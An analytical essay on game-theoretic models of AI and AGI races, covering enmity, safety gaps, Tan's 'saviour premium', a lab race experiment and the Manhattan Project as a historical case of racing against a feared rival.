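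Decisiveness probably changes during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end, when extra effort brings predictable progress. If so, two rivals could behave responsibly for years while remaining as hostile as ever, then start neglecting safety near the end. However, their model keeps m fixed, so this is an interpretation of the model rather than a result they derive.

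Decisiveness also affects whether states should know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low. In their simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness passes about 6. But the difference may not be large in very decisive races. With the same figures and no luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49 per cent whether knowledge is public or private.

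In the model so far, the loser's system is harmless because the loser never gets to use it. In practice, several teams may run dangerous tests before anyone wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety depend partly on the loser's care, and find that both sides become less careful. With no luck, μ at 1 and an enmity of 1, two states that know nothing about their capabilities each choose a safety level of 0.5 if only the winner's care matters, but 0.25 if the loser's matters equally. The level falls because half of the protection each state would have as the winner now depends on its rival's precautions.

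### Does a laggard become safer by catching up?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard that catches up either makes the race more dangerous or leaves the danger unchanged, because the leader's safety level depends on its lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a different conclusion for some races in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a study of when states deploy a technology before learning how to control its risks.

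If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back from using the risky technology unless it catches up, so catching up increases the shared risk. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners and gambles on gaining an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

The two models probably disagree because they treat the laggard's recklessness differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader heads off a reckless laggard by becoming less careful itself, so the laggard never uses its dangerous system. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a desperate laggard may deploy the technology, and a careful leader cannot prevent the damage. A large lead protects against the leader becoming careless, but it can increase the danger from the laggard if that rival is both capable and hostile.

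Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also warn about risk compensation, in which people respond to better protection by taking more risks. When states are holding back from deploying the most dangerous technologies, making those technologies safer may tempt them to go ahead, which would cancel some or all of the safety gain.

A state may also take risks because it wrongly believes it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles in the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles quickly and had 40 by 1961, but then learned that the Soviet Union had four.

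This fits the idea that a state will race harder if it thinks it is behind, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because building many missiles is different from skipping precautions on each one. The United States also had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after discovering that it was ahead, so its mistaken belief that it was behind can explain only the beginning of the build-up.

### Do people who fall behind cut corners?

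In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a simple race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split it.

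Unsafe also paid slightly more in each round. But the winner, unlike the losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The game rewards the same small cuts in safety that trap the leader in the model. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, each player gets 59 units if both always choose Safe. If one of them switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player takes the whole prize with a setback risk of only about 7 per cent, and can expect about 103 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 27.

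The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often.

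The higher figure for the 10 per cent group is hard to interpret. The researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponents. When a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The odds were only about 1.3 times as high in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and that result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

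The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates go the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. These results are hard to interpret partly because choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the analyses as exploratory and caution against reading them as cause and effect.

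In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the laggard cuts more corners than the leader, and the experiment gives this prediction limited support at best. The experiment did not test enmity, because the players were strangers competing for a small prize, every loser faced the same loss whoever won, and a winner's setback did the loser no harm. A test of enmity would have to make losing to some rivals worse than losing to others, and check whether players facing those rivals chose Unsafe more often. The setback would also have to hurt both players, since the teams in the model hold back because they fear a shared disaster.

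## What changes when the leader believes its rival is reckless?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the stake is enmity times the safety level when two teams would be equally careful. A leader that expects its rival to be less careful has another reason to win, because it thinks a disaster is less likely if it does. This applies even if the leader would be happy to see the rival succeed.

### Splitting the stake

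With A's own safe success worth 1 and a disaster worth 0, as before, A can expect s_A if it wins at a safety level of s_A, and s_D × (1 − e) if D wins at a safety level of s_D. A's stake is the difference, which has two parts:

stake = (s_A − s_D) + s_D × e

A's stake in the race is the difference between what winning and losing are worth to it, and it has two parts. The first is recklessness, the extra chance of disaster if D wins. The second is hostility, which is A's enmity (how much it dislikes D succeeding safely) times the chance that D succeeds safely. If A's safety level is 0.8, D's is 0.6 and A's enmity is 0.5, winning is worth 0.8 to A and losing is worth 0.3. The stake is therefore 0.5, of which 0.2 is recklessness and 0.3 is hostility.

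| A's safety | D's safety | A's enmity | Recklessness | Hostility | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 | −0.04 |

A very reckless rival is more likely to cause an accident but less of a threat as an enemy, because its system will probably fail before the rival can use it against anyone.

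The first two rows show what happens if A gives D a safety technique that raises D's level from 0.6 to 0.8. A's expected result from losing rises from 0.3 to 0.4. A therefore gains from helping if it might lose, and has less reason to race. The gain shrinks as enmity rises and disappears at an enmity of 1. Above 1, A would rather D's system failed, and helping D would hurt A.

The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", taken literally, describes an enmity above 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind a rival. Much less enmity would be enough to make a leader accept such a risk. With the figures in the first row, A prefers winning to losing as long as its own safety level is above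 0.3, so it would accept a risk of disaster of almost 70 per cent to stop a rival whose own risk is 40 per cent.

Fear of recklessness alone could not justify that. With no enmity, A wants to win only while it is safer than D. In the last row, A is more reckless than D and has little enmity, so it does better if D wins.

### Why a shared disaster might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a disaster, however severe, may not make everyone slow down. The paper models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. The game ends when one player deploys. That player is the leader, and the other is the follower.

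The leader pays a cost, I. With probability s its system is safe and it gets a prize, P. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs each player L. The follower pays nothing and, in the simplest version, gets nothing from a safe success, but it suffers the same loss in a disaster. The expected results are:

Leader: sP − (1 − s)L − I

Follower: −(1 − s)L

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever sP is greater than I, however large L is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

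Suppose the prize is 100, the disaster loss is 1,000, the cost is 10 and both players have a safety level of 0.8. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. Deploying loses money on average, but each player would rather deploy than follow. If the disaster loss were 2,000, the payoffs would be −330 and −400, and leading would still be better by 70.

Tan's model has two thresholds for the size of the prize. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize exceeds I/s, here 12.5, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − s)L)/s, here 262.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss. A worse disaster raises only the upper threshold, so the region grows. Deployment benefits the two players together only if the prize exceeds 512.5, because each would suffer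 the disaster.

The follower may also get a share, S, of the prize. The thresholds are then I/((1 − 2S)s) and (I + (1 − s)L)/((1 − S)s). For any share below one half, the first is lower than the second, and the region exists, if

L > S·I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − s))

The paper gives a different condition that includes the current prize. This must be a slip, because neither threshold depends on the current prize. When the follower's share is zero, the printed formula shows whether deploying for a particular prize would lose money. The proof that the region grows with L also subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order. Neither mistake affects the main conclusions. If the follower's share is 10 per cent and the other figures are unchanged, the region exists whenever the disaster loss is above 6.25.

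### The saviour premium

Now suppose A believes that its own safety level is 0.8 and that D's is only 0.6. Deploying is still worth −130 to A, but following is now worth −400, so A prefers to lead by 270. Of this, 70 is the expected prize minus the cost. The other 200 is Tan's *saviour premium*, the disaster loss times the perceived safety gap:

L × (s_A − s_D) = 1,000 × 0.2 = 200

The premium is so large that A would go first even if the prize were worthless, since −210 is better than −400. The disaster loss no longer cancels out, so a larger loss makes A more eager to lead. Tan concludes that the players who worry most about disaster, and about whether their rivals are careful enough, have the strongest incentive to hurry. A limited accident that made everyone take the danger more seriously could therefore speed up the race.

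The premium can also be negative, although Tan considers only players who think they are safer than their rival. If D's safety level were 0.87, A would be indifferent between leading and following, and if D were safer still, A would rather follow. The risk of a shared disaster therefore deters a player from leading when it knows it is clearly less safe than its rival.

We can also split the same example into a recklessness part and a hostility part. A values its own safe success 1,100 more than a disaster and 100 more than D's safe success, so its enmity is only about 0.09. The recklessness part is 0.2 × 1,100 = 220 and the hostility part is 0.6 × 100 = 60. Subtracting the cost of 10 gives 270 again. The premium is 20 smaller than the recklessness part because it leaves out A's better chance of a safe success.

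Tan writes that the loser of an AGI race would also lose its sovereignty, but the payoffs don't include this. A follower gets nothing if its rival succeeds safely, which is no worse than if nobody had deployed. If A instead lost 450 when D succeeded safely, A's enmity would be 0.5 and following would be worth −670.

Fear of disaster could make a developer both more careful in building a system and quicker to release it. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a developer that expects to lose more from a disaster will often give up less safety in order to compete. This seems to contradict Tan's conclusion about worried players, but the two models cover different decisions. The developer in the 2023 paper chooses how safe to make its system, while Tan's players take their safety levels as given when they decide whether to deploy.

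The premium also depends on the leader's deployment stopping the rival's. This is automatic in Tan's game, which ends when somebody deploys. Suppose instead that D deploys anyway after A does, and that the two systems fail independently. Both are then safe only 48 per cent of the time, and A's expected payoff is 48 − 520 − 10 = −482, which is worse than the −400 it would get by letting D deploy alone. So a safer leader reduces the danger only if its success prevents the rival from deploying or persuades it not to.

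### What if the rival would also wait?

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not attack keeps the peace. In the standoff, a worse disaster does deter attack, because it counts only against attacking. Tan's threshold for a nuclear first strike has the same formula as the upper threshold in the AGI race. The only difference is that when a player waits, the rival deploys in the race but nobody acts in the standoff.

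Many real cases lie in between. Let q be the probability that D deploys if A does not. If the two are equally safe and the alternative is that nobody deploys, A goes first when

P > (I + (1 − q)(1 − s)L) / s

With the original figures, the prize has to exceed 12.5 if D is certain to deploy, 137.5 if D has a 50% chance of deploying, and 262.5 if D is certain to hold back. The disaster term cancels completely only when D is certain to deploy.

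Waiting may also give A time to make its system safer. Suppose A could deploy at a safety level of 0.95 if D held back. That would be worth 95 − 50 − 10 = 35. If A again believes that D's safety level is 0.6, going first is better when

−130 > −400q + 35(1 − q), or q > 165/435, about 0.38

A should therefore go first only if it thinks D has more than a 38 per cent chance of deploying while A waits. The table gives this break-even probability for other figures.

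| A's safety now | D's safety | Disaster loss | A deploys now | A waits, D deploys | A waits, D holds back | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1,000 | −130 | −400 | 35 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1,500 | −230 | −600 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 35 | 0.93 |

Believing that the rival is reckless lowers the break-even probability from 0.70 to 0.38. If D is also hostile, so that A would lose 450 even if D succeeded safely, it falls to about 0.23. But waiting is always worthwhile if D is unlikely enough to deploy its system. Even if that system were certain to cause a disaster, A should wait if D had less than about a 16 per cent chance of deploying it.

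The third row weakens Tan's claim that a worse disaster speeds up the race. If D will certainly deploy, raising the loss from 1,000 to 1,500 increases A's gain from going first from 270 to 370. But a larger loss also makes it worse for A to deploy now at a 20 per cent risk of disaster, which it could reduce by waiting. Together, these effects raise the break-even probability slightly. If A cared only about avoiding disaster and was willing never to deploy, it would be choosing between causing a 20 per cent risk for certain and possibly facing a 40 per cent one, so it should go first only if D was more likely than not to deploy.

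The last row tests a popular version of the argument. *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that nobody would normally build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but argues that in a winner-takes-all race "the rational move is to ignore the risk". With these figures, a player should take that 50 per cent chance only if it is at least 93 per cent sure that an equally dangerous rival will deploy if the player doesn't.

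A reckless rival is much more worrying if it is likely to deploy soon, because a rival that waits has more time to make its AI safer. Tan assumes that safety rises with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly, according to s = 1 − exp(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. If A took five years to reach 0.8, it would need another 4.3 years to reach 0.95, and D would have to hold back all that time. If D reached 0.6 in the same first five years, it would be at about 0.82 by the end of the wait. If D deployed only then, A would get about −182 instead of −400, and the break-even probability would be 0.76.

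In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine whether players can expect each other to wait. In their model, written for the American research organisation RAND, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer harm.

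Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth nothing, and a country that develops normally has a 20 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. If neither accelerates, each can expect 50. With a shared cost of 20, a country that accelerates alone can expect 80 − 20 = 60, so it gains by accelerating. With a shared cost of 50, it can expect only 80 − 50 = 30, so it does better if neither accelerates. But if its rival is accelerating, then at this higher cost it can expect 50 − 50 = 0 by accelerating too and 20 − 50 = −30 by developing normally.

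At the higher cost there are therefore two equilibria, one in which both countries accelerate and a better one in which neither does. The shared cost drops out of a country's decision only if its rival is already accelerating, because the country then bears that cost whatever it does. If the rival would otherwise hold back, the full cost counts against accelerating first. With these figures, a country should accelerate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is above 40 per cent.

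Tan replies that this model describes countries choosing before a race has begun, while in a race that is under way the opponent's acceleration is "the default". This claim about q may be true of a particular race, but the cancellation of the disaster term doesn't prove it. A rival that is already racing may still be years from a deployable system. Tan accepts that a leader who could verify this would go back to weighing costs and benefits as usual. But Tan expects such restraint to break down near the end of the race, when a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

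Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a simpler example about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it does not, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and builds.

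At an enmity of 1, the stake equals the leader's own safety level, so China's recklessness does not affect the decision. The United States would build whenever it thought China's chance of building was above 10 per cent, which is the United States' own risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both countries recognise the dangers, each would prefer that neither built, and each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They think a country races because it distrusts its rival, and that better information about the rival's plans could change its decision.

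### Can each side think it is the safer one?

If A's safety level is 0.2 higher than D's, then D's is 0.2 lower than A's. The two true gaps always add up to zero, so at most one side can be right to see a premium. But both can believe in one, for example if each has a true safety level of 0.7 but thinks its own is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.6.

Both then calculate that deploying is worth −130 and following is worth −400, and that going first is better if the other has more than a 38 per cent chance of deploying. The true values are −240 for deploying and −300 for following. There is no premium, and the true break-even probability is about 82 per cent. If each side knows that the other has made the same calculation, it will also expect the other to hurry. Two mistaken estimates can therefore cause the rush that each side feared, with a 30 per cent risk of disaster that each believes is 20 per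 cent.

A real gap that both sides acknowledged would have a very different effect. Suppose A's safety level really is 0.8, D's is 0.6 and both know it. D can expect 60 − 400 − 10 = −350 from deploying. If D holds back and A deploys later at 0.95, D can expect −50. D would rather leave the race to A, so A can wait. D would hurry only if A's safe success would lower D's payoff by more than about 316, over three times the value of the prize. In this example, a real safety gap starts a race only if the reckless side also misjudges its own safety or is very afraid of the safer side.

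Developers could make such misjudgements without being vain. Each can see its own precautions in detail but has to guess at much of what its rival does. Each has also chosen the approach to safety that looked best by its own imperfect estimate, so even if two approaches are equally good, each developer will tend to overrate the one it chose. Real gaps in safety are also possible. Tan expects developers who invest different amounts in safety research to end up with different safety levels.

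In theory, talking could settle the disagreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same assumptions, and know each other's current estimates, cannot keep disagreeing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, discuss this result but note that people often start from different assumptions and may be unable to share honest estimates. Two secretive rivals are far from meeting Aumann's conditions. Even so, his reasoning gives A some reason to doubt its own view when it learns that D, which has information A lacks, also believes itself the safer of the two.

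Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way, and leave differing perceptions for later work. Their safer equilibrium might be harder to maintain if each country thought only the other's acceleration was dangerous.

### Is this the unilateralist's curse?

Tan describes the saviour premium as a formal version of the *unilateralist's curse*, a term from Bostrom and colleagues. The curse arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each wants what is best for all and acts if their own estimate of the benefit is positive. Since only one of them has to act, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which is probably too high.

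Suppose the action would do harm, with a value of −1, and each person's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly act about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent, even though nobody is selfish or biased.

The saviour premium exists only because the value of the action depends on who takes it, which is not the case in the curse. People under the curse act because they think the action is good in itself, and would do so even if they were sure nobody else would. A player who sees a saviour premium may think deployment harmful and go ahead only to prevent a worse one. The premium can also arise when every estimate is correct, and Tan's formula contains neither random errors nor the number of players. The two problems are separate, although both can lead to deployment that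 is too early.

The curse can still affect an AGI race, because developers have to estimate their own safety. With a prize of 100, a disaster loss of 1,000 and a cost of 10, a developer that feared no rival would deploy only at a safety level above about 0.92. Suppose every developer's true level is 0.9 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single developer would wrongly deploy about 18 per cent of the time, and at least one of five developers would do so about 63 per cent of the time. The number of chances for a mistake is the same even if some developers want the prize for themselves.

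People who understand the curse can allow for it, which Bostrom and colleagues compare to bidding cautiously to avoid the winner's curse. If the possible values of the action centre on zero and vary as much as the errors in people's estimates, two people should each act only when their estimate is above 0.54, and four only when it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that it is a mistake to think the curse applies to any group of decision-makers, however rational they are.

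This correction works less well in a race. A person who demands stronger evidence before publishing a secret makes publication less likely, but a developer that does the same while a rival is waiting to deploy may leave the decision to a rival with a lower standard. The developer should still apply the same caution to its estimate of the safety gap. If it is more convinced of its own superiority than anyone else is, it should suspect that it has overestimated the gap, and therefore the premium.

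Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any one person can spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation. An agreement to hold back is such a plan. If each of five developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the premium is large enough to justify going first, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one breaks the agreement.

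## What does the race for the atomic bomb show about a feared rival?

In the race models, a leader has to estimate how likely its rival is to go ahead. The scientists who built the first atomic bombs had to make that estimate in wartime. Many joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, because they feared Germany would build one first. Historians have since studied the German records, so we can compare what the Allies feared with what Germany was doing. We can also see what happened once the fear had gone.

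### A weapon wanted only because of the enemy

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist working in Liverpool when the war began. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he says he thought of a bomb early in 1939 but put the idea aside. That August he showed his rough calculations to his old professor in Poland, who found no mistake but said he would not do such work himself. A few weeks later Germany overran Poland, and Rotblat overcame his scruples.

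Rotblat reasoned that Germany would not dare use a bomb if Britain could retaliate. In a 1985 article, excerpted in Miller (2005), he writes that he never envisaged the Allies using theirs, even against Germany. His stand-alone incentive to build a bomb was therefore zero at most, and his whole stake came from the harm a German bomb could do. Albert Einstein, who had helped warn President Roosevelt about the danger, felt much the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as later saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

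Rotblat's plan differs from the races in the models, which end when one side wins. A deterrent makes a rival's bomb less harmful but doesn't prevent it, so it would still work if it were built second. The danger for Rotblat was a long period in which only Germany had the bomb.

### Guessing at a rival from one's own laboratory

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the middle of 1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the uranium research at Chicago, wrote in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had seen no intelligence about the German work, but assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also supported the case for expanding his own programme. That summer the Americans moved from research to production.

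Compton was nearly right about what the Germans knew. According to the historian Mark Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), German scientists had shown by the end of 1941 that a reactor was feasible, at almost the same time as the Americans and the British. A 150-page report then urged the German army's weapons office to begin work on an industrial scale. The office refused because the war had turned against Germany, other projects needed the same resources, some of the materials were scarce and a bomb was a distant prospect. It left the research at laboratory scale and never reconsidered. Germany had therefore dropped out of the race about six months before Compton wrote his memo.

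He wrongly assumed that the Germans would act on what they knew. The Germans thought a bomb would take too long to affect the war and wrongly concluded that the Americans were very unlikely to build one either, so they did not believe they were in a race. *Heisenberg's Dresden story* (Wellerstein, 2013) discusses a story that the physicist Werner Heisenberg told after his capture, with slightly different details each time. He said that a German official had asked him in 1944 about a rumour that the Americans were threatening Dresden with a uranium bomb, and that he had dismissed the possibility.

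On Walker's account, a decision about resources took Germany out of the race. An outsider would have struggled to detect that decision, because Germany's physicists carried on with much the same research. Walker finds no support in the documents for Heisenberg's postwar suggestion that he and his colleagues had steered the work away from weapons for moral reasons. He asks why they would have obstructed a bomb they already thought could not be built before the war ended. He also rejects the claim by Samuel Goudsmit, an American physicist who investigated the German programme, that the Germans had misunderstood how a bomb would work.

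### Would waiting have been safer?

Given what anyone could know in 1941, the fear was reasonable. The New York Review of Books points out that experiments in Germany in December 1938 had led to the discovery of fission, the splitting of the uranium atom. HistoryNet adds that the Germans were known to have begun uranium research two years before the Americans. They later rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient of one type of reactor, after the Allies had damaged it.

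Berlin could also have decided differently, since the report to the weapons office recommended a much larger effort. If the Allies had waited for proof, they might have had no time to respond. The Americans took about three years to get from the decision to start production to their first test. If they had started only after spies found a German bomb factory in, say, 1943, they would have finished in 1946 at the same pace.

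We now know that a German bomb would have been unlikely even if the weapons office had agreed. The Americans had far more resources than the Germans and nobody was bombing their factories, yet they did not finish until after Germany had surrendered. But in 1941 physicists did not know how much work a bomb would take, and early British estimates made it look far cheaper than it was.

As the Allies built the bomb, they learned how much it really took, which was also evidence about whether Germany could build one. When Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, the scale of the American effort convinced him that Germany could not manage anything similar in the middle of a war. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was less sure and thought the Germans might find an easier way to enrich uranium. Still, the Allies had much stronger reasons to start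 in 1942 than to believe in a German bomb two years later.

### Why the fear outlasted the evidence

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, did not set up a dedicated group to investigate the German work until late 1943, more than a year after the move to production. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, explains that the bomb made it vital to know about an enemy's scientists, laboratories and universities, as well as its existing weapons.

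The British had better sources, including a spy at a German scientific publisher. They could account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of industrial construction. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, and they told the Americans.

Groves replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he would not consider the question settled until someone had explained away German scientists' early interest in the subject and the reports that Germany had enough raw material. Preston (2017) argues that the Allies went to such lengths because of this combination of uncertainty and fear of the worst case.

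There is a good argument for Groves's caution. The worse a German bomb would have been, the smaller the chance of one needed to justify carrying on. That minimum chance is the break-even probability from the race models. But Groves set it close to zero, and no intelligence service can prove that a secret programme does not exist. He also seems to have counted only the danger of stopping, even though the physicist Niels Bohr was already warning colleagues at Los Alamos that the bomb could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union.

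Other officials changed their minds sooner. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. In June he told some of them that it had been in a race early on, now using the race to justify what the project had already spent.

The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe with Goudsmit as its chief scientist, gathered direct evidence. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot told his interrogators in Paris, many of whom did not fully trust him, that the Germans had made little progress. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where Goudsmit found a large collection of German scientists' papers. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in any reasonable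 time. Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

The fear fell as the evidence came in, but this took over a year longer for Groves than for the British. The news also spread unevenly. Rotblat says that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Martin Sherwin, the historian interviewing him, was surprised by so early a date and believed that Los Alamos as a whole heard much later. Rotblat was sure of the date because that conversation had made him decide to leave.

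### Could the test have set fire to the air?

At a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton at his summer cabin in Michigan, according to the Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer*. The writer Pearl Buck later reported Compton's view that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending human life. If he said this, he dreaded a German victory but thought a global disaster far worse, the reverse of "Better dead than Red".

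The danger was that the bomb would heat the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei began to fuse, and that the energy from fusion would heat the next layer of air and spread the reaction. But very hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation that mostly escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

Teller and the physicist Emil Konopinski worked on the comparison. In 1946, they and a third physicist wrote the detailed version now available, deliberately exaggerating the danger wherever measurements were missing. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they come close enough to touch. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental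 support. They wrote this a year after the first test, so the argument that reassured people beforehand may have been somewhat different.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the race for the atomic bomb as a case of giving up safety for speed. They report that Teller privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests, and they think the government went ahead partly because of uncertainty about Germany. *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise gives fear of Germany as part of the reason.

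Fear of Germany may explain why work on the bomb continued in 1942, when it was still an open question whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. It cannot explain why anyone accepted the remaining doubt at the test on 16 July 1945, because Germany had surrendered on 8 May and further delay could not have helped Hitler. It is also unclear how much safety anyone gave up. The physicists had three years to check the problem while others built the factories, and many of them considered it settled. The physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on the end of the world, but James Conant, one of the project's senior scientific administrators, thought for an instant that the flash meant the atmosphere had ignited.

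The German leadership heard a similar warning. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a recollection that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. Germany had by then largely given up on a bomb for practical reasons, so the warning probably made little difference. Still, Hitler's reaction suggests that even a very hostile rival could dislike a risk that also threatened him.

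### Why did the work continue?

Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that once it was clear Germany had abandoned its bomb, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

He wondered why others who had joined for the same reason stayed. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought that most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb. This is his impression from private conversations, which he wrote down forty years later.

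Rotblat's departure did not prompt anyone else to reconsider working on the bomb. The security chief at Los Alamos first confronted Chadwick with a file accusing him of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union. The accusations were discredited, but Rotblat still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. So his colleagues did not hear that Rotblat, who had joined to stop Germany, thought the job was over.

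The project's leaders had other uses in mind for the bomb well before they ruled out a German bomb. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the work would change if the intended target were Japan instead of Germany. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb was meant to subdue the Soviet Union. In his article, Rotblat wrote that Groves called this the real purpose of the project, but in the 1989 interview he described it as only one of the purposes. The second version fits better with Groves's persistent worry about Germany in 1944.

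A project that was worth starting only because of a rival can still be worth finishing after the rival drops out. Suppose having a bomb is worth 40 to the Allies, a German bomb would do them 200 worth of harm, and building one costs 100. With no rival, they would not start, because the cost exceeds the bomb's value. If Germany is certain to succeed unless they do, building the bomb is worth 240 to them, the bomb's value plus the harm avoided, so they go ahead. Now suppose Germany drops out after the Allies have spent 80. Finishing costs only 20 more, which is less than the 40 the bomb is worth to them. These figures are invented and leave out any harm the bomb itself might do, including the arms race that Bohr expected. But the example shows how an organisation can carry on after its original reason has gone without acting out of habit or deceiving anyone.

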